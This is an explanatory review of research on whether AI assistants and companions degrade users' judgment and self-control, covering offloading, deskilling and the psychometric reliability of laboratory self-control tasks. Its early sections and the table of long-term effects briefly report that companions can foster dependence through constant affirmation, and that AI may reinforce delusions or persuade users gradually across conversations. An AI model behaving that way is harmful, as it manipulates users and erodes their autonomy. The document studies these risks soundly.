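# Measuring whether AI assistants and companions degrade users' judgment and self-control

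## What would count as harm to judgment or self-control from using AI?

Conversational AI became a mass product after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) cites estimates that more than a billion people now use some form of generative AI. Much of the research on how regular use affects people concerns two capacities, judgment and self-control. Judgment is the ability to weigh evidence and advice and to reach decisions that are sound and well-calibrated, meaning that people are about as confident as they have reason to be. Self-control is acting on long-term goals when an easier or more tempting option is present.

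An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot or agent that people use mainly to get tasks done or find things out. An AI companion is a chatbot that people use mainly for conversation, friendship, romance or emotional support. The distinction depends more on the use than on the product, since someone can ask ChatGPT about their taxes and later talk to it about a breakup. It is unclear how people divide their time between these uses. Chalkidis and Søgaard discuss a 2025 survey by Zao-Sanders, based mostly on Reddit posts, that ranked therapy and companionship first among uses. They also discuss a study of ChatGPT by OpenAI and the US National Bureau of Economic Research, which found that practical guidance, writing and information seeking made up nearly 78% of use.

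With assistants, the worry is about the tasks people hand over. Psychologists call handing a mental task to a tool or another person "cognitive offloading." People have long done this with notebooks and maps, but AI has widened the range of tasks they can offload. The psychologist Evan Risko told TIME (2026) that AI is "starting to creep into the things we thought were cognitively ours." TIME's examples included analyzing information, generating ideas and making decisions.

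One worry about AI companions is attachment and overuse. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that companions can relieve loneliness and calm people in distress. It also reviews evidence that a companion that is always available, nearly always affirming and has no needs of its own can make some users dependent on it and less tolerant of friction in human relationships.

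### Five outcomes

A manager might use an AI assistant for a year to draft every difficult email, including refusals, complaints and an apology to a client. A claim that the assistant has harmed her could mean any of five things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

Her emails might be worse with the assistant than without it. She might accept a draft that promises a refund the company does not give, or one so smooth that it enrages an already angry client. To test for this, a researcher could have her write some emails with the assistant and some alone, in comparable situations, and ask readers who do not know which is which to rate them. This harm may end when she stops using the assistant. Often the assistant will improve her emails, but her own impression is a poor guide to how much. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites experiments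 in which ChatGPT raised people's scores on logical reasoning while they overestimated how well they had done.

Now suppose she became a manager only a year ago and had never had to write such emails. With the AI's help, her drafts may be excellent all year while she fails to learn to write one herself. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) argues that because people acquire skills through practice, handing the practice to an AI will almost certainly interfere with learning. Researchers could check by giving her an unassisted test (one taken without AI) and comparing her with new managers who had done their own drafting. Even if her score had risen over the year, a smaller rise than theirs would be evidence of harm.

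Deskilling is the loss of an ability that a person already had. If the manager had ten years' experience before she started using the assistant, a poor unassisted email today might be a sign of deskilling, or she might always have written poor emails. Researchers can distinguish the two only if they have a measure of her skill from before she used the assistant. Chalkidis and Søgaard add that deskilling is gradual, so researchers should look for partial loss. Losing a skill also doesn't imply a broader cognitive decline. Cash and colleagues distinguish learned skills from basic cognitive abilities such as working memory and selective attention, which respond little to training and so may also resist disuse. They leave open whether decades of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, would have a different effect.

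The manager may also still be able to write the email but no longer be willing to try. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, to give up language models for four working days. One graduate student, who had always had ChatGPT revise her English emails to her professor, decided that they did not have to be perfect, and also put tasks off until the study ended. Another participant gave up on organizing information that she would normally have passed to the model. With only ten participants, all heavy users, and no comparison group, the diary study can illustrate this outcome but cannot show how common it is. An ordinary writing test would miss it because the test requires the manager to write the email, when the question is whether she would choose to. Researchers could instead measure how long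 she keeps trying before she gives up, and how many emails she postpones when the assistant is down. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports declines in both willingness to persist and unaided performance, which should be scored separately.

Finally, she may lose control over her use of AI. She resolves to write a condolence note in her own words, opens the assistant anyway, regrets it, and does the same the following week. Chalkidis and Søgaard use Goodman's definition of addiction, which requires recurrent failure to control a behavior and continuation despite significant negative consequences. On that definition, hours of use prove little without evidence that she repeatedly used the assistant more than she intended and kept doing so despite the harm. More natural examples involve companions, such as a user who means to talk for twenty minutes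 and is still talking at three in the morning. As of 2026, neither of the main psychiatric manuals lists AI addiction as a formal diagnosis.

Bad emails written with AI help, failure to learn and deskilling mostly concern judgment, at least where the skill involves making decisions. Reluctance to try and loss of control over AI use concern self-control.

### Harm that one conversation does not reveal

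A transcript of any single session, in which the manager asks her assistant for a draft and thanks it, would probably look fine. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) defines longitudinal effects as those that become more pronounced, or only appear, over longer periods of interaction. It sorts them into four types: socio-affective (feelings and relationships), cognitive, epistemic (beliefs and values) and clinical.

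| Type | Long-term effect | Why it takes many sessions to show |
|---|---|---|
| Socio-affective | Attachment to the AI as if to a person | The bond strengthens as the system remembers past conversations |
| Socio-affective | Emotional dependence that displaces other people | Social habits shift only with sustained use |
| Cognitive | Offloading and deskilling | Skills fade through lack of practice |
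| Cognitive | Over-reliance and misplaced trust | Trust drifts away from accuracy as use becomes habit |
| Epistemic | Reinforcement of delusions | Risk rises as context accumulates |
| Epistemic | Convergence of political or moral views | Very small shifts add up |
| Epistemic | Persuasion spread across conversations | Each piece is too slight for a check on one session |
| Epistemic | Drift in goals and values | Goals change over months and years |
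| Clinical | New or worsening mental-health problems | Escalation appears only in the trajectory |
| Clinical | Compulsive use | Frequency and intensity climb over time |

The paper gives the example of a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. This may be curiosity if it happens within one conversation, but may point to higher risk if it is spread across ten weekly sessions. The paper lists possible harms but does not estimate how many users suffer them. It also does not list reluctance to try, which fits somewhere between deskilling and the loss of agency that Mitchell and colleagues mention in passing.

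### Compared with what?

Tracking someone for a year does not by itself show what caused a change. Over that year, the manager may also have taken on worse clients, slept badly or had a child. To isolate the effect of AI, we would have to compare how she is now with how she would be if she had used it less. Nobody can observe the second, so every method in this field is a way of finding a substitute for it.

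A comparison with "less AI" also has to specify what the person would have done instead. Denton and colleagues note that people offload tasks they would otherwise have done themselves, given to somebody else or left undone. If the manager's deputy used to write the difficult emails, the manager has lost no practice by giving them to the assistant.

*The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (Ru, 2026) separates three changes that a year of better emails could reflect: in what the person and the AI achieve together, in the AI itself, and in what the person can do alone. A new model every few months could improve the person's emails while their unaided writing gets worse. Ru therefore asks that anyone who claims a change in human ability support it with periodic diagnostic tests, such as short tasks without AI or comparisons in which everyone works with the same fixed model.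 One delegated email cannot establish a decline in skill, and a claim about months or years needs repeated measurement over that period. The paper is theoretical and has no data, but the need for such tests is hard to dispute.

Ru also distinguishes carrying out a step from governing the work, which means setting the goal and criteria and making the final decision. The manager could decide for herself to refuse, and on what grounds, then let the assistant write every word of the refusal. She could also write it all herself after getting the idea to refuse from the assistant. Counting AI-written sentences would be a misleading way to measure her use of judgment, because it would show more reliance on AI in the first case, where she made the decision herself.

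### Three questions that need different measures

People often confuse three questions: whether this kind of AI use harms managers on average, which managers it harms, and whether it has harmed a particular manager. A study that answers one may be useless for another.

Researchers can't observe how the same people would have done under the other condition, so the best way to estimate the average effect is to compare them with a second group chosen by chance, which is called randomization. If researchers randomly pick half of 400 managers and tell them to give up the assistant, the two halves should differ at the start only by luck, and a later gap in their scores estimates the average effect of the instruction. Researchers often express such a gap as Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average.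 If one group averages 70 points and the other 67, with a standard deviation of 10, d is 0.3. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 53 studies of skills that people had stopped using, in which the loss grew from almost nothing just after training to a very large d of about −1.4 after a year. But the manager still reads, edits and sends her emails, so a figure for complete disuse is a poor forecast for her.

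If the assistant improves half the managers' skills and weakens the other half's by the same amount, the average effect is zero. To find out whom it harms, researchers have to compare its effect across groups, such as newcomers and veterans. Finer distinctions require a test that ranks individuals reliably. Reliability is how consistently a measure ranks people when nothing about them has changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some well-known laboratory tasks show a solid average effect but still rank people badly. Validity is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, and a reliable test can lack it. For example, a grammar quiz could rank managers in the same order every week without showing whether they know when to apologize.

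Results can also depend on whether a study compares heavy users with light users (a between-person comparison) or the same person's weeks of heavy and light use (a within-person comparison). Heavy users may write worse emails because weak writers are more likely to seek help, even if nobody's writing suffers in the weeks when they use the assistant more. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* makes the related point that surveys taken at one moment link heavier AI use to lower critical-thinking scores without establishing that any skill declined. Within-person comparisons remove stable differences between people, but a week of heavy use may also be a week of unusually difficult emails.

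The hardest question is about one particular manager. Even a flawless trial that found an average d of 0.3 would not show whether she lost, gained or stayed the same. She needs her own earlier scores, preferably several, on a test whose random error is small compared with the change in question. If her score typically varies by five points by chance, a fall of four doesn't show a decline. Even a real fall could come from the sleepless year rather than the assistant. Ru's periodic unassisted tests would at least give her a record of earlier scores, which almost nobody has now.

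### Is offloading a harm at all?

Some philosophers and researchers would object that the manager's low score without AI is no loss if she will always have AI. This idea goes back to the extended mind thesis of Andy Clark and David Chalmers. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* explains the thesis through their best-known example, in which Inga remembers that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street, while Otto, who has dementia, looks it up in the notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and so counts as part of his mind. On this view, testing the manager without her AI assistant is a bit like testing Otto without his notebook.

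This side has some historical support. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' skills. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) argues that offloading is not harmful in itself, and that the concern is "answer offloading", where people hand over the work a task is meant to teach. Oh and colleagues interpret the disruption in their diary study as a sign that work had adapted to a new tool, rather than as skill loss. One of their participants, a researcher, saw no reason to learn to code unaided because she expected never to have to, and it is hard to say she was wrong.

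But the argument holds only under certain conditions. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'* gives them for satellite navigation, which has no inherent downside if the directions are always available and rarely mistaken. ChatGPT is not always available, as when an outage at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted it in November 2025. A few hours without an assistant may be a nuisance for the manager but could matter much more to someone with a patient waiting.

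Errors are the more serious difficulty, because somebody has to catch them. Denton and colleagues point out that offloading may erode the expertise people need to supervise AI. The comparison with calculators is weak here. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026) argues that calculators were safe because students learned the basics first and the tool could do only part of the work; no calculator could build a model or explain a result. Generative AI produces plausible output at every level, so by default it leaves no part of the work for people to practice. The research on calculators also hints at this problem. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that the older of the two meta-analyses found an exception at grade 4, where calculator use harmed paper-and-pencil skills.

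The remaining objection is that users may become dependent. Krakauer calls a tool complementary if users keep their competence after the tool is gone, as with a map, and competitive if using it erodes their competence, as satellite navigation seems to. In his mathematical model, people gain competence from the steps they perform and lose it through the steps they hand over, and the temptation to hand over rises sharply once competence falls below a threshold. This produces two stable states, competent and dependent, and two people with identical access can settle in different ones. In his simulations, a person who never learned the task becomes dependent once the tool's availability reaches about 38% of the maximum, compared with about 87% for a well-trained person. Reducing access slightly afterwards does not restore the lost competence. These thresholds come from a model, and Krakauer grades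 the evidence for two stable states as moderate and indirect. If he is right, though, a manager cannot assume that she can reverse her choice to offload whenever she likes.

The "always has the tool" argument seems sound for work that the user can easily check, such as an email's spelling. It is much weaker for judgment, because checking itself requires judgment, and it barely applies to loss of control over use, where the constant presence of the tool is part of the problem. The argument does mean that unassisted tests, which show how people perform in an outage and whether they have learned, need to be paired with a test that allows AI and isolates what the person adds. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites a precedent in the US National Assessment of Educational Progress, which sorts its mathematics questions by how relevant a calculator is to solving them, and proposes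 examining what an AI could do alone on each item. For the manager, that might mean giving her a fluent draft that contains a promise the company cannot keep and seeing whether she sends it.

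## Why do reliable laboratory effects often fail to tell people apart?

To test whether heavy use of an AI assistant goes with weak self-control, a researcher needs a self-control score for each person. Tasks from experimental psychology are a convenient source because they run on any computer, take about twenty minutes and time responses to the millisecond. Some of these tasks produce the most dependable effects in psychology, but several of them rank people so inconsistently that someone near the top of a group this month could easily be in the middle next month.

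### Four tasks

In the Stroop task, people see color words and press a key to report the color of the letters. When the word "red" appears in blue, the correct answer is "blue", and people usually respond more slowly than when the word and color match. The Stroop cost is a person's average response time on mismatched (incongruent) trials minus their average on matched (congruent) trials. Researchers use it as a measure of how well someone suppresses an automatic response, in this case reading.

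In the flanker task, people press a key to show which way a central arrow points while ignoring the arrows beside it, which may point in the opposite direction. The flanker effect is again a difference between two average response times, and researchers treat it as a measure of resistance to distraction.

In the go/no-go task, letters appear one at a time and people press the space bar for every letter except one. Because most trials call for a press, pressing becomes a habit. The main score is how often people press when they should have held back.

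The stop-signal task tests whether people can cancel a response they have already begun. They press a key to identify a shape, but on a quarter of trials a tone signals them to stop. Researchers can't observe the moment of stopping, so they infer it. The computer plays the tone later after each success and earlier after each failure, until the person fails about half the time. If someone normally responds in 500 milliseconds (ms) and fails about half the time when the tone comes 250 ms after the shape appears, stopping takes them about 250 ms.

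All four tasks instruct people to withhold an easy response. That seems a little like writing a condolence note yourself when an assistant could easily write it for you. Whether scores on such tasks predict everyday self-control is a question of validity, but a task that cannot rank people consistently is unlikely to predict it.

### Two meanings of "reliable"

Experimenters call an effect reliable when nearly everyone shows it and it appears again whenever someone repeats the study. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) gives the example of the Stroop effect, which appeared in every attempt when many laboratories ran the same procedures. Researchers who study individual differences call a measure reliable when it ranks people in the same order each time. Hedge and colleagues point out that what makes an effect reliable in the first sense can make it less reliable in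 the second.

The usual statistic for consistent ranking is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between people. Variance is the square of the standard deviation. For people tested twice,

ICC = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + error variance + variance between sessions)

Variance between sessions comes from shifts in the whole group's scores, such as when practice makes everyone faster the second time. Error variance arises when some people's scores go up and others' go down for no systematic reason. The square root of error variance is the standard error of measurement, which is the typical size of the random error in one person's score.

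Suppose two tasks each slow people by 60 ms on average, with a standard error of measurement of 15 ms and no practice effect. On one task, people's true slowing has a standard deviation of 20 ms. The variance between people is 400 and the error variance is 225, so the ICC is 400 ÷ 625, or 0.64. The observed scores have a standard deviation of 25 ms (the square root of 625), so the average effect is 2.4 standard deviations.

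On the other task, people are more alike, with a true standard deviation of only 10 ms. The ICC falls to 100 ÷ 325, or 0.31. But the observed scores have a standard deviation of about 18 ms, so the average effect rises to 3.3 standard deviations. An experimenter would prefer this task because the effect is easier to detect with few participants. The first task is much better for finding out which users have weak self-control, although both tasks measure each person equally precisely.

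Psychologists have spent decades choosing and refining tasks to produce reliable effects in experiments. Hedge and colleagues suggest that this has favored tasks on which people hardly differ.

### The same people, three weeks later

To see how well such tasks rank people, Hedge and colleagues ran three studies with 50, 62 and 42 undergraduates, who did the same tasks in two 90-minute sessions about three weeks apart. The first two studies used the four tasks above. In each session, participants did 720 trials of the Stroop task, 720 of the flanker task, and 600 of each of the other two, far more than is practical in most studies of individual differences. They also filled in the UPPS-P, a 59-item questionnaire on five aspects of impulsivity, such as acting rashly when upset and failing to persevere.

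| Measure | ICC, first study | ICC, second study | Standard error of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop cost | 0.60 | 0.66 | 21 and 24 ms |
| Flanker cost | 0.40 | 0.57 | 15 ms in both |
| Stop-signal time | 0.36 | 0.49 | 39 and 35 ms |
| Go/no-go errors | 0.76 | 0.76 | 5.4 and 6.5 percentage points |
| UPPS-P, five scales | 0.70 to 0.87 | 0.73 to 0.89 | 0.18 to 0.30 points |

A reliability of 0.4 is commonly called moderate, 0.6 good and 0.8 excellent. None of the four tasks reached 0.8 on its main score. The estimates are imprecise because each study had only about 50 people. The 95% confidence interval for the flanker effect in the first study runs from 0.12 to 0.61, so the task could be anywhere from nearly useless to fairly good for ranking people.

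The two flanker results also illustrate the formula. The task was equally precise in both studies, with an error of 15 ms, but the ICC was 0.40 in one and 0.57 in the other. Leaving aside shifts between sessions, those figures imply true standard deviations of about 12 and 17 ms. The second ICC seems to be higher because the students in that study differed more from one another.

The third study had a more extreme case, the Navon task, in which people see a large letter made up of small ones, such as an H built out of S's, and identify either the large letter or the small ones. People are faster with the large letter, and in this study the advantage was robust and about the same size in both sessions. But its ICC was zero, so using it to sort people would have been no better than chance.

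Similarity among the students does not seem to explain why the tasks ranked them poorly. Their scores varied about as much as those of samples from the general population, and their questionnaire answers ranked them well. Real changes in self-control over the three weeks do not seem to explain it either. Such changes would make scores from two halves of one session agree much better than scores from two sessions, but Hedge and colleagues did not find this for most of the key measures.

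The table alone doesn't justify relying on the questionnaire. Hedge and colleagues note that designers of such questionnaires want them to capture stable traits, so the scores should resist the influence of circumstances. A scale like that might rank AI users well every year, yet its scores might barely change if their self-control got worse.

### How subtraction removes the differences

People who are quick on congruent trials are usually quick on incongruent trials too, partly for reasons unrelated to control, such as how fast they can press a key. Researchers subtract one average from the other to remove this general speed and leave only the delay caused by conflict. The subtraction works, but it also removes most of the differences between people, because those were mostly differences in general speed.

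Suppose that people's true average times have a standard deviation of 40 ms in each of two conditions and correlate at 0.95 between them, and that each measured average has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 ms. Either condition alone would have a reliability of 0.94. Subtracting one from the other reduces the true standard deviation to under 13 ms, because nearly all the variation between people is common to both conditions. The independent errors combine, raising the error's standard deviation to about 14 ms, so the reliability of the difference is only 0.44. In Hedge and colleagues' first study, the flanker times had ICCs of 0.74 for congruent trials and 0.66 for incongruent ones, but only 0.40 for the difference.

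Some researchers have therefore proposed dropping the subtraction and scoring only the incongruent trials. Rey-Mermet, Haaf and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this in *How can we achieve a good measurement of attentional control*. First, difference scores are sometimes reliable. When people alternate between two tasks, such as judging whether a number is odd and whether it is large, the extra time they need on trials where the task changes is also a difference score, and its median reliability across studies is 0.82. Second, response times on incongruent trials depend on control but also on everything else that makes a person fast or slow. A researcher who used them might conclude that heavy AI users have better control when they are only younger and quicker with a keyboard.

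The stop-signal time is also calculated by subtracting one time from another, in this case the tone's delay from the person's usual response time. It depends on people approaching the task the same way in both sessions, and Hedge and colleagues suspect that some of their participants slowed down to wait for the tone in only one. Go/no-go errors involve no subtraction, which may be one reason they did best of the four.

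### What low reliability costs a study of AI use

Random error in a measure weakens its correlation with anything else, which statisticians call attenuation. Charles Spearman worked out by how much in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose the true correlation between how much people use AI and their score on a control task is 0.20. The behavioral measures in Hedge and colleagues' studies had an average reliability of 0.45. Assume a reliability of 0.60 for the measure of AI use, since people report their own habits imprecisely. A researcher should then expect to see a correlation of 0.20 × √(0.60 × 0.45), or about 0.10.

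Halving a correlation roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20 at the usual threshold for significance, a study needs about 194 people. For a correlation of 0.104, it needs about 720. A team that planned for 194 people would probably miss the smaller correlation, and might wrongly report that AI use is unrelated to self-control.

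Noise shrinks correlations on average, but in a small study it will sometimes produce a large one by chance, and journals prefer to publish large ones. Hedge and colleagues warn that the published literature can therefore overestimate effects, even though error usually makes them harder to detect. So a large correlation between chatbot use and Stroop scores in a study of 60 students would deserve suspicion.

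Spearman's formula can also be reversed to estimate the true correlation, by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. When Hedge and colleagues did this for their own tasks, the correlation between stop-signal times and go/no-go errors rose from 0.52 to 0.90. But the reliabilities are estimates too, and dividing by a small, uncertain number gives erratic results. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* (Rouder, Kumar and Haaf, 2023) reports a simulation in which the true correlation was 0.80 and the corrected values ran from 0.38 to 1.72. About one in ten exceeded 1, which is impossible for a correlation.

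Researchers can still use an unreliable task to show that one group does worse than another on average, though noise has its own effects on trials and change scores. Unreliability most limits the answers to two of the three questions about harm: which people AI harms and whether it has harmed a particular person.

### Would more trials help?

Much of the error arises because the same person's response time varies greatly from trial to trial. Rouder and colleagues estimated this trial noise in 24 existing tasks and found that its standard deviation was about eight times that of the true differences between people. Averaging over more trials reduces the error. If each condition has L trials, the error variance of a difference score is twice the trial noise variance divided by L. With the eight-to-one ratio, reliability is 1 ÷ (1 + 128/L).

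The table applies that formula to the example above, keeping the true correlation with AI use at 0.20 and the reliability of the AI-use measure at 0.60.

| Trials per condition | Reliability of the task score | Expected correlation with AI use | People needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.24 | 0.08 | about 1,370 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.10 | about 740 |
| 240 | 0.65 | 0.13 | about 500 |
| 500 | 0.80 | 0.14 | about 410 |

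These figures are for a typical task and assume that trial noise is the only source of error, but they are realistic. With 240 trials per condition, the Stroop effect in Hedge and colleagues' studies had ICCs of 0.60 and 0.66. Adding trials improves reliability most when there are few to begin with, and it cannot make up for a poor measure of AI use.

Adding people makes the estimated correlation more precise but, unlike adding trials, does not reduce its attenuation. Rouder and colleagues write that a study with many participants and few trials gives "high confidence in a greatly biased estimate." This problem is relevant to research on AI because the obvious way to study millions of users is a short task on a phone, which gives few trials per person.

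Long tasks create other problems because people get bored and get better at the task. Kucina, Wells and colleagues (2023), in *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks*, found that true differences between people shrank with practice, so each extra block of trials added less reliability than the formula predicts. They also cite a survey of Stroop studies in which the number of trials had no effect on reliability.

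### Would better statistics help?

The usual analysis reduces each person to one number and treats that number as exact. A hierarchical model keeps every trial, treating each response time as a draw from that person's own distribution and each person as a draw from a population. It uses the variation within each person's trials to estimate how much of the apparent difference between people is trial noise, and it pulls extreme scores toward the group average when the data support them only weakly.

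Haines, Kvam and colleagues (2025), in *A Tutorial on Using Generative Models to Advance Psychological Science*, applied models of this kind to Hedge and colleagues' data. With simple averages, the correlation between the two Stroop sessions was 0.50 in one study and 0.63 in the other. With the models, it was between 0.75 and 0.84. For the flanker task, the correlations were 0.32 and −0.13 with simple averages and between 0.64 and 0.74 with the models. Haines and colleagues conclude that the tasks are sound and the problem is how psychologists analyze them.

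Hedge and colleagues had reported a reliability of 0.57 for the same study in which Haines and colleagues found −0.13. Haines and colleagues kept trials and participants that the original analysis had excluded, and used an ordinary correlation instead of an ICC. A measure is fragile if such choices can change its reliability that much. The models' estimates for the two flanker studies were similar, which is an advantage of using them.

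But the higher figures do not mean that the scores have become more reliable by the same amount. Like Spearman's correction, a model estimates roughly the correlation that would appear without trial noise. An ICC of 0.60 and a modeled correlation of 0.80 can both be correct for the same data, because the ICC describes the scores the researcher has and the modeled correlation describes the scores she would have with unlimited trials.

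Haines and colleagues are clear that a researcher has to put both measures in a single model, for example every Stroop trial together with every week of recorded AI use, and estimate the correlation there. She cannot extract a score for each person from a fitted model and expect those scores to correlate better with something else. A team with the right skills can build the joint model, and it could remove most of the bias from a study of AI use. It would be much less useful to somebody who wants to know how her own self-control compares with other people's, because her own trials are still noisy.

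The estimates are also imprecise. For the Stroop task in the first study, one model gave 0.81, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 1.00. Rouder and colleagues, who had helped develop and promote these models, had hoped to show that the models could recover true correlations between tasks from studies of ordinary size. They found instead that researchers must choose between simple averages, which are badly biased, and models, which remove the bias but leave a wide range of possible answers. They now think the models' main benefit is that this wide range discourages people from reading too much into their data.

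More elaborate modeling does not guarantee a high correlation between sessions either. *Joint Cognitive Models Reveal Sources of Robust Individual Differences in Conflict Processing* (2026) used Hedge and colleagues' data and another dataset to fit models of how people accumulate evidence before responding. The median correlations between sessions for conflict effects ranged from 0.13 to 0.48. These models split the conflict effect into several parts, so the correlations are not directly comparable with those of Haines and colleagues. Still, they make it hard to believe that the analysis was the only problem with the tasks.

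### Would better tasks help?

If people differ too little on a task, researchers can redesign it so that they differ more. Kucina and colleagues tried this in a series of online experiments. In their flanker task, they placed the arrows very close together and shifted the row at random, so that participants could not fix their eyes on one spot and ignore the rest. They also combined the Stroop task with the Simon task, in which a stimulus on the left of the screen may call for a key on the right, so that two kinds of conflict added up. In some versions, a third of trials asked for a second response based on the information people had been told to ignore. This stopped them from cheating by, for example, blurring their eyes to avoid reading the words.

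The conflict effects became larger, and people differed more from one another. The new flanker task reached what Kucina and colleagues call good reliability in 72 trials, compared with 614 for Hedge and colleagues' version. The combined task, with the second response, took 122 trials. The researchers also presented the tasks as a video game in which players hunted enemies behind boxes, but plain versions worked about as well.

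Their scale gives higher values than the ICC. A score of 0.9 means that the true standard deviation is about twice the standard error, which gives an ICC of about 0.80. The 0.8 they call "adequate" corresponds to an ICC of about 0.65. Even so, an ICC of 0.80 from 72 trials would be a great improvement and make it practical to include a control task in a large survey of AI users.

Kucina and colleagues measured reliability within one session. They expect it to be lower when people are retested after days or weeks, as they would be in any study of sustained AI use. They also did not test validity. Making a task harder in new ways may widen differences between people in something other than control, such as the ability to keep two sets of rules in mind.

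Snijder, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks*, examined a battery of tasks designed around a theory that distinguishes preparing for a conflict in advance from reacting when it occurs. The battery has conditions that encourage each. Its reliability over time was still poor by conventional measures, but good to excellent for almost every task and condition when estimated with hierarchical models. This improvement came from the statistics, whereas Kucina and colleagues improved reliability largely by changing what people saw and did.

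Even with the models, correlations between different tasks in the battery stayed low. This is an old problem. In twelve publications listed by Rouder and colleagues, the highest correlation between Stroop and flanker scores is 0.23. Noise could explain much of this, since in their simulation a true correlation of 0.78 shrank to 0.33. Resisting a distracting word (Stroop) and resisting distracting arrows (flanker) may also be largely separate abilities. Rouder and colleagues could not settle the question with a large dataset on four tasks. Snijder and colleagues' result somewhat favors separate abilities, because the correlations between tasks stayed low while estimated reliability rose. If the abilities are separate, even a reliable Stroop score is a poor measure of a person's control in general, and a study that found no link between that score and AI use would rule out very little.

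*A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* (2026) reports a study in which people took 24 tests twice, including tests of attention control, memory and reasoning. On the first occasion, all but one had acceptable reliability within the session, and the other narrowly missed the cutoff at 0.68. The results suggest that researchers who choose carefully can find cognitive tests that measure individuals consistently, at least within a sitting.

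### Perhaps people hardly differ

All these remedies depend on people differing substantially, and on some tasks they may not. Haaf and Rouder, whose work Haines and colleagues cite, have argued that "everybody Stroops", meaning that every person is truly slower when word and color conflict. Haines and colleagues' own models also showed the effect in all 47 participants in the first Stroop study.

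If so, the size of the average effect limits how much people can vary. If a task's average effect is 60 ms, and people's true effects follow a bell curve with almost nobody's below zero, their standard deviation can hardly exceed 30 ms. For an average effect of 30 ms, the limit is about 15 ms, which is no more than the error in Hedge and colleagues' flanker scores. Hedge and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their data, where the main problem seemed to be that people differed too little relative to the measurement error.

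More trials can still help in principle, but the number needed becomes impractical. If the true standard deviation between people is 10 ms, an ICC of 0.80 requires a standard error of 5 ms. Hedge and colleagues got 15 ms from 240 trials per condition, and cutting the error to a third takes nine times as many trials, or 4,320 across the two conditions. At the pace of their sessions, each person would spend about two hours on the task, even if trial noise were the only source of error and practice changed nothing. A hierarchical model could usefully show that the differences were small, but it could not make them larger. Redesigning the task might, if people differ more under harder conditions, but researchers would then have to show that the new differences still reflect control.

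## Which measures capture self-control outside the laboratory?

A task that ranks people consistently is still useless for studying AI's effect on self-control if people who score well give in to temptation as often as everyone else. To find out which measures track behavior in daily life, researchers have given large groups both tasks and questionnaires and compared the scores with what participants report about their drinking, health and money.

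### Fifty-nine measures, 522 people

*Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery* (Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues, 2019) used data from 522 adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each participant completed 37 tasks and 22 questionnaires. Most concerned self-regulation, the ability to regulate behavior to serve longer-term goals, which is close to self-control. Others covered working memory, learning, personality and similar areas. The researchers extracted 193 scores, 129 of them from the tasks.

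People's scores on tasks were almost unrelated to their scores on questionnaires, even though some of the tasks and questionnaires were supposed to measure the same traits, such as impulsivity.

The researchers then used factor analysis to combine scores that rise and fall together, which left 12 scores from the questionnaires and five from the tasks. They used these to predict eight self-reported outcomes, including binge drinking, daily smoking, obesity, mental health and income. For their main results, they tested the predictions on participants whose data they had not used to fit the model, so that chance patterns would not make the model look more accurate than it was.

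The questionnaires explained 10% of the variance in outcomes on average, ranging from 3% to 29%. The tasks explained 1% on average and 6% at most. Explaining 10% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32, and it would reduce the typical error in a guess about one person's drinking by only about 5%. A measure this accurate is useful for studying groups, but not for judging an individual.

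To measure reliability, the team had 150 people take the whole battery again, after an average of 115 days according to *A large-scale analysis of test-retest reliabilities of self-regulation measures* (Enkavi, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2017). The average reliability was 0.80 for questionnaires and 0.45 for tasks. These figures may overstate the reliability of a single score, because Eisenberg and colleagues label the questionnaire figure as the reliability of an average over sessions, which is higher. If both figures are for averages over two sessions, the reliability of a single session would be about 0.67 for questionnaires and 0.29 for tasks.

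The five combined task scores were highly reliable but still predicted little, so noise cannot be the whole explanation. Eisenberg and colleagues suggest that the tasks may measure abilities largely unrelated to these outcomes, or that laboratory tasks are too contrived to resemble ordinary life.

In a reply to the full 2019 paper on the retests, Naomi Friedman and Marie Banich argued that questionnaires and tasks assess different aspects of self-regulation, and that researchers need both. That seems right. A stop-signal task may be a good measure of how fast people can stop a movement, whether or not it predicts smoking. But someone who wants to know whether people are losing control over their chatbot use needs evidence that a measure relates to that kind of control, and so far there is little such evidence for the tasks.

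### Do other studies agree?

*A meta-analysis of the convergent validity of self-control measures* (Duckworth and Kern, 2011) combined 282 samples with 33,564 participants, each of whom had at least two measures of self-control. It sorted the measures into four types. Executive function tasks include the Stroop and go/no-go tasks. In delay tasks, people choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, or try to hold out for the larger one. The other two types are self-report questionnaires and questionnaires that an informant, such as a parent or teacher, answers about the person.

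| Measures compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Two executive function tasks | 0.15 |
| Two delay tasks | 0.21 |
| Two self-report questionnaires | 0.50 |
| Two informant questionnaires | 0.54 |
| Self-report and informant questionnaires | 0.48 |
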